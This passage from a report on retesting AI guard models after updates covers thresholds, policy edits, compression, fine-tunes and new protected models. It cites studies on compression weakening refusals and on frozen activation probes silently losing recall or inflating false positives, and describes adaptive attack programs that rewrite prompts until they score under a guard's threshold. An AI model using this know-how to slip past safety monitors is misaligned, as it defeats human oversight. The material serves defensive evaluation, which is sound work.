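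Rolling back also undoes whatever the update fixed. Version 4 of Sangfor's guard did worse than version 3 on a general moderation benchmark, but returning to version 3 would have lowered its F1 on gambling from 98.6 to 60.0. If the new version misses harm that the old one caught, running both until a corrected version is ready may be better than using either alone. If the new version blocks too much, the team can raise the threshold at once and keep at least part of the improvement, or go back to the old version if no threshold gives acceptable results.

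## How much retesting does each kind of change need?

A team can use the same release stages for every change to its guard model but vary the tests it runs beforehand, because a new base model can change every score, while a new threshold changes none of them.

Retesting can mean either a rerun or full OOD revalidation, which take very different amounts of work. In a rerun, the team runs the stored regression suite, including the held-out attack families, on the new version, which mostly takes computer time. In full OOD revalidation, the team also gathers new evidence from attack families that neither version has seen, red-teaming with equal effort against both versions, and a fresh sample of live traffic. This takes staff time, often days or weeks.

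The table is a reasoned proposal, not an established standard. An earlier result "stands" if the team can quote it for the new version without rerunning the test.

| Change | What can change | Earlier results that stand | Least testing | What should trigger full OOD revalidation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New threshold | Verdicts, but no scores | All stored scores, and AUC | Recalculate recall and false positive rate for each part of the suite | Relying on a stricter threshold to stop attackers who adapt |
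| New policy text or template | Any verdict | None | Rerun, plus cases whose correct label changes and similar cases whose label doesn't | A new category of harm, or many flips on clear cases |
| Compression | Mostly borderline verdicts, sometimes a whole language or skill | None | Rerun on both versions, with flips counted by language and attack family | Pruning, training during compression, or a clear loss in any group |
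| Small fine-tune | Any verdict | None | Rerun with harmless cases from every older task, and a threshold check | One-sided training data, a clear loss in a held-out family, or a fixed number of patches since the last full test |
| Retraining with added data | Any verdict, partly by chance | None | The same, with a second random seed if possible | A held-out loss larger than the gap between seeds, or a fixed date |
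| New base model or tokenizer | Everything | None, though the test cases remain useful | Full revalidation | Always |
| New language or input type | Nothing on old inputs | All results on old inputs | A new suite for the new inputs, with its own threshold check | Always, for the new inputs |
| Same guard, new protected model or traffic | What a text guard reads, or every score of a probe | A text guard's results on identical inputs | Rescore stored acceptable prompts (for a probe), and label a fresh sample | A probe on a fine-tuned or replaced model, or a new attack technique |

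A release that combines several changes needs the tests for each of them, run on the finished combination.

### New thresholds

Stored scores are enough to test a new threshold, because changing the threshold preserves the ranking of cases. Suppose 41 of 50 prompts in a held-out family scored above 0.5, and 35 of those scored above 0.73. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.73 would lower recall on that family from 82% to 70%.

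Stored scores are less reliable for red-teaming. Suppose an attack program rewrites a prompt until the guard lets it through, and stops at a version that scores 0.45 against a threshold of 0.5. A threshold of 0.4 would block that prompt, but the program would have kept searching and might have found one that scores 0.39. A team that relies on stored scores will therefore overestimate how much a stricter threshold helps against an attacker who adapts, and has to run the attack again to measure the actual effect.

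### New policy text

After a policy edit, the guard may change verdicts that the edit shouldn't affect, or fail to change those that it should.

The evidence on unwanted changes comes mainly from general-purpose models acting as judges. Besides the rewording tests described earlier, Weng and colleagues added irrelevant details to the policy, such as version numbers and notes from a review committee. Between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts flipped, mostly from safe to unsafe. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate, but its verdicts also changed 6.8% of the time when it was rerun on an identical prompt, so some of its flips were noise. That model had the fewest excess flips from rewording under one base policy and the most under another. A team therefore can't measure its guard's sensitivity to wording once and reuse the figure for later policies.

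When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed. Of the 516 changes across five models, 515 went from unsafe to safe, as they should have.

Dedicated guards may be worse than general-purpose models at following a real policy change. *LPG* (2026) took content that broke a policy and deleted only the rule that the content broke, so the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a guard that reads a written policy, changed its verdict in 36% of cases. The general-purpose Qwen3-4B changed its verdict in 64%, and in 82% when it reasoned before answering. DynaGuard does use its policy, since its F1 fell from 57% to below 6% without a policy, but it often kept blocking content that the remaining rules allowed.

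*SingGuard* (2026) attributes this kind of failure to guards learning to connect surface patterns with fixed labels, so a new policy in the prompt may not change their judgement. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) found a similar weakness in models that screen images. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested five configurable guards and ten frontier models and found their performance especially unreliable when rules depended on one another or the policy defined a new concept. A team that adds a new concept to its policy should therefore expect more testing than one that corrects the wording of a sentence.

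SingGuard's developers label the same training content under different policies, which gives four groups: content that becomes unsafe, becomes safe, stays safe, or stays unsafe when the policy changes. A team could build its test the same way, with 50 cases in each group for every rule it edits. Running the test twice under the old policy would show how many verdicts to expect to flip from noise alone.

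Some guard models, such as WildGuard, can't take a policy as input. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) reports that WildGuard did much worse on custom policies. Changing the policy of such a guard means fine-tuning it and running the tests that a fine-tune requires.

### Compression

Teams often check a compressed model by confirming that it still writes well. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether that check is also enough to ensure safety. The study covered six open language models with up to about seven billion parameters, in 51 configurations that included 45 compressed versions and the baselines. Each configuration was given the same text quality and safety tests, including how often it refused harmful requests.

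Nine compressed versions looked acceptable because their text quality was no more than two points below the baseline, but their refusal rate on harmful requests fell by at least ten points. A tenth version narrowly missed the quality limit. Across all ten, the refusal rate fell by 11.4 to 68.2 points.

| Compression format | Versions tested | Acceptable-looking versions with degraded refusal | Largest change in refusal, by AI judge |
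|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF, about 5 to 8 bits | 16 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| GGUF, about 4 bits | 6 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| GGUF, about 2 to 3 bits | 12 | 3 | 16.4 points |
| AWQ and GPTQ, 4 bits | 11 | 7 | 56.8 points |

GGUF is a family of formats for running models on local computers, and AWQ and GPTQ are two other common compression methods. The two groups of 4-bit versions behaved very differently, so the number of bits alone is a poor guide to the risk. The largest losses also need some caution. In a 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 1B, refusal fell by 68 points while the text-quality score rose by 8.5 points. Rounding weights shouldn't improve a model that much, so a difference in software or prompt formatting may have contributed.

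None of the six models was a guard, and refusing a request is different from classifying it. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to a guard's. For each of six chat models, they counted the danger-related words that were prominent in its internal state just before it began its answer. They used these counts to separate 313 forbidden requests from 320 harmless ones with alarming wording.

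With 8-bit compression, the AUC of this measure changed by about 0.01 at most. With 4-bit compression, it fell from 0.895 to 0.854 in Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model and the base of Sangfor's guard, and by no more than 0.006 in the others. Despite the drop in this internal measure, Qwen3-1.7B did not give harmful answers more often in that test.

Pruning, which removes weights, looks riskier than quantization, which rounds them. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, located the internal direction that controls refusal in two Llama chat models. Quantization left its position unchanged, while pruning half the weights usually moved it. Removing the smallest weights from Llama 2 raised the success rate of plain harmful requests from 16% to 60%. A more selective pruning method raised the rate only to 17%,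 but did more damage under some attacks.

The most detailed results for a compressed guard come from Meta. Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, reduced a guard from 2.8 to 0.4 gigabytes so it could run on a phone. They removed a quarter of its layers, stored its weights in 4 bits, and trained it to imitate a larger guard. The table compares the compressed guard with the uncompressed 1B version.

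| Language | F1, original | F1, compressed | False positive rate, original | False positive rate, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.899 | 0.904 | 9.0% | 8.4% |
| French | 0.939 | 0.873 | 1.2% | 7.2% |
| German | 0.851 | 0.847 | 6.0% | 13.5% |
| Portuguese | 0.798 | 0.844 | 10.8% | 11.2% |
| Hindi | 0.815 | 0.782 | 8.8% | 10.4% |

A team that tested only in English would have concluded that the compressed guard was slightly better. In German, the false positive rate more than doubled, but F1 barely moved because the guard also caught more harmful content. Since the compression included training, the result is closer to that of a retrained guard than a rounded one. Rounding alone had smaller effects in the compressed versions of Llama Guard 3 and Shieldstral described earlier, but those effects also varied by language.

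Compression can also affect one safety behaviour more than another. In *Jagged Robustness* (2026), deception and refusal degraded independently, and the subtler of the two was more sensitive. A rerun after compression should therefore cover every language and attack family in the suite, even when the overall average has hardly changed.

### New weights

How much a guard model forgets depends heavily on what the update contains, so a patch made entirely of harmful examples needs more retesting than a balanced one of the same size. Repeating the retraining with a second seed helps the team judge whether a five-point loss on a held-out family is more than random variation between runs.

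The stored test cases are still useful after a switch to a new base model, but the attacks among them were chosen because they beat the old network. The team has to search for the new network's weak spots, so this kind of change always needs full revalidation. A certified range for the weights could one day exempt some small updates from testing on familiar inputs, but it would not cover attacks disguised in new ways.

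### New languages and input types

When a team extends an unchanged guard to a new language, all the guard's earlier test results remain valid, but they are weak evidence of how it will handle the new inputs. In Fedorov and colleagues' tests, the uncompressed 1B guard wrongly blocked 1.2% of acceptable responses in French and 11.1% in Italian, even though Meta had trained it with multilingual data. The error rate could differ more for a language with no training data, so the team should check the threshold before enforcing any verdicts.

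The same applies to a new field of use. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested 19 guards in eight domains and found that a guard could do well in one domain and poorly in another. Results were more consistent within a domain. For example, a guard that did well on private messages tended to do well on streaming comments. A company that already screens one social media product could reasonably start with a smaller test for a second one than for a legal assistant.

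### A new protected model

Replacing the protected model doesn't change the verdicts of a guard that reads only the user's text, so the guard's earlier test results remain valid. Those results may no longer be good enough, however, because a more capable model can do more harm with the prompts that get through. An output guard also has to judge responses in a new style, so the team needs to label a fresh sample of them.

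Probes are much more exposed to updates of the protected model, because these updates change the activations that probes read even if every prompt stays the same. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models, froze the probes, and then applied 12 kinds of update to the models. The probes were meant to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data, and prompts that the model should refuse. Duan counted a drop in AUC of at least 0.05 as large.

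| Update to the protected model | Combinations tested | Large drops in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Compression, three families of method | 840 | 1.9% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 720 | 43.3% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | 720 | 43.2% |
| LoRA on a compressed model (QLoRA) | 240 | 53.8% |

Probes retrained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was still there but had moved. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports the same contrast between compression and fine-tuning. Duan recommends revalidating probes by default after any fine-tune. Combining changes may add risk, based on the QLoRA figure, but that figure covers only one set of training data, while the LoRA figures average over three.

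A probe may not be safe to keep after a model update, even if its AUC is stable. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model with a later public release. Across 18 such comparisons, the false positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one, yet no AUC changed by more than 0.0058.

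In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% when an instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B replaced the base model. An upward shift in scores explains the increase. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution, a threshold that flags 1% of them is 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 standard deviations above the new average, and about 15% of harmless prompts exceed it. The scores of harmful prompts rise by the same amount, so the ranking of prompts and the AUC don't change.

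Scores can also move down. When version 0.2 of Mistral's instruction-tuned model replaced version 0.1, the probe's recall fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, but its AUC barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973. A team that monitored only AUC would have missed the loss of half the probe's detections.

Ten of the 18 comparisons started from a base model without instruction training, and most of those replaced it with an instruction-tuned one. That is a bigger change than most routine product updates. The false positive rate changed by a factor of two or more in nine of the ten, but in only two of the other eight. The two groups also differed in how the models received the prompts, so the kind of update may not explain the whole gap.

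Restoring the false positive rate after an update takes little work. The team rescores its stored harmless prompts with the new model and sets the threshold at the same percentile as before. In Shire and Kim's first nine comparisons, this brought the average false positive rate to within 2% (relative) of its target. Recall can still fall, and in the worst case it dropped from 39.6% before the update to 35.1% after the threshold was reset.

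Resetting the threshold on ordinary prompts can also miss errors on harmless prompts that look dangerous. When Phi-3.5-mini replaced Phi-3-mini, the false positive rate on the main test set rose by only about a sixth, but the probe flagged more than twice as many of XSTest's safe prompts. The stored file should therefore include prompts of this kind, scored as a separate group.

### Rules that already grade changes

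The FDA has faced the same problem with AI medical devices. Under its guidance, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. The plan has three parts: the changes the manufacturer expects to make, the methods it will use to develop, validate and release them, and an assessment of their impact. Once the agency has reviewed the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each.

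Similarly, Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk AI system undergoes a "substantial modification." Article 3 defines this as a change, made after the system reaches the market, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alter the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider determined and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications.

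The advice from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the closest match to guard models because it deals directly with misuse safeguards. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers state what a safeguard must achieve, describe the safeguards they plan to use, gather evidence that these work, plan regular reassessment, and decide whether the evidence and the reassessment plan are sufficient together. The summary recommends reassessment over time, for example as new jailbreaks develop, but does not sort updates by type. In another document, AISI lists new ways to circumvent safeguards among significant external developments.

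| Framework | What decides how much review a change needs | Does it bind guard models? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plans | Whether the reviewed plan covers the change | No, unless the guard is part of a medical device, and the guidance itself is a set of recommendations |
| EU AI Act, substantial modification | Whether the provider planned the change, and whether it affects compliance or purpose | Only as part of a high-risk system, such as a tool for screening job applicants |
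| AISI principles | Regular reassessment, including as attacks develop | No, they are recommended practice |

For most guards, then, these are examples to copy. The most useful idea in the American and European rules is to classify changes before making them. A team that writes its own version of the table in advance, with limits for each row, has less room to call a risky patch "small" when it wants to release it. AISI's principles cover a case that approach misses, since a guard nobody has changed can become inadequate when attackers find a new technique.

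### Should every update get the full test?

The best argument for full revalidation after every update is that small edits can have large effects. For example, moving an exception within a policy can change verdicts. The amount of training is also a poor predictor of its effect. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B on a public safety dataset for 25 steps, after which a probe's false positive rate rose to as much as 21 times its target, depending on the layer it read. The highest rate was about 10 times the target after 100 steps, and only 1.6 times after 25 steps on general instructions.

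*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* makes the strongest recommendation, which is to retrain embedding-based classifiers at every model update. At a simulated drift of about 2%, a classifier's AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, while its average confidence fell by only 14%. The classifier made 72% of its errors with more than 80% confidence, so a team monitoring confidence would have seen little wrong.

That simulation probably overstates the danger. The researchers added random noise to the embeddings instead of updating a model. By their formula for Gaussian drift, noise of 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions has a length of about 0.6, compared with 1 for the embedding. This would turn the embedding by about 30 degrees, not the 1 degree they report. In Shire and Kim's real updates, the AUC hardly changed at the layers the probes used.

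People can also misjudge which changes are small, as CrowdStrike did when it gave its configuration updates fewer checks than its code. If every update followed the same rule, nobody would have to make that judgement or be tempted to choose the lightest category under pressure.

But delaying a patch leaves a known hole open. Sangfor's guard needed an update about every four days. If every patch had to wait 14 days for full revalidation, an average of 3.5 known holes would be open at any time, even if the team tested patches in parallel. With a one-day test, the average would be 0.25. These holes certainly exist and attackers may already be using them, while a patch may or may not do damage.

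Full revalidation also uses up new attack families, which are hard to replace. If each round needed three, Sangfor's 14 successful updates would have required 42 in two months. The MLCommons taxonomy of single-message jailbreaks lists only 17 mechanisms. A team that tried to keep up would soon be testing on minor variations of old attacks instead of new families.

Grading retests by kind of change is worthwhile only if the kinds differ in risk. Duan's results suggest that they do, at least for probes, since large drops were more than 20 times as common after LoRA fine-tuning as after compression. Such averages are a risky basis for skipping tests, though, because in Kadadekar's results some 4-bit versions lost most of their refusals while others barely changed.

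Much of the disagreement goes away if the stored test suite is rerun after every change that affects the model's scores, and only the search for new evidence varies with the kind of change. A rerun usually takes hours, and it would catch the effects of a misplaced exception or of compression that made the model worse in one language, if the suite covers them. It can't reveal a new weakness to an attack that isn't in the suite. Graded testing leaves that risk unchecked for a limited time, so it needs a set date or number of patches after which the full test is due, however small each change seemed.

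### An urgent patch

Suppose that on Monday, November 9, 2026, a customer reports that version 4.3 of a guard lets through harmful requests written as spreadsheet formulas. The red team confirms the problem when the guard blocks only 12 of 60 such requests. The team fine-tunes the guard with LoRA on 500 examples, half of them harmless formulas, to produce version 4.4. This counts as a small fine-tune in the table, so it needs a rerun and a threshold check.

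The rerun finishes overnight. Version 4.4 blocks 55 of 60 new harmful formulas and wrongly blocks 2 of 60 harmless ones. On 600 held-out prompts from 12 attack families, it misses 14 that version 4.3 caught and catches 11 that version 4.3 missed, which is no clear change overall. But eight of the 14 new misses are translated requests, a family in which version 4.4 has only one new catch. If nothing has changed, the chance of a split at least that uneven is about 4%. With 12 families to compare, one such result could easily be luck, and the team can't determine by Tuesday whether version 4.4 is worse at catching translated requests.

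It therefore releases version 4.4 on November 10 and keeps version 4.3 running beside it, blocking a request if either version would. This closes most of the new gap and keeps all the old detections. On 3,000 acceptable requests, version 4.3 alone wrongly blocks 30 and the pair blocks 41, so the false positive rate rises from 1.0% to 1.4% while both versions run. The release record lists the unfinished work and names one person responsible for it.

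| Remaining test | Due | Condition for retiring version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 fresh translated requests, run on both versions | November 13 | No clear loss of recall |
| Red-teaming, with equal attempts against each version | November 20 | No attack that works much better on 4.4 |
| Three attack families that neither version has seen | November 24 | Recall within the team's written limit for each |

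The record must also state what happens if the team misses a testing deadline. A credible rule is to keep both versions running, despite the extra wrong blocks, and to stop all non-urgent releases until the tests are complete. This would give product staff their own reasons to want the tests finished. Automatic rollback is less credible because it would reopen the vulnerability that made the patch urgent, so the team would be unlikely to carry it out.

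If another urgent patch arrives on November 14, the unfinished tests carry over to version 4.5 with their original deadlines. The team can run them once, on version 4.5. If each patch reset the deadlines, a team that patches every four days could postpone full revalidation indefinitely while following its own rules.
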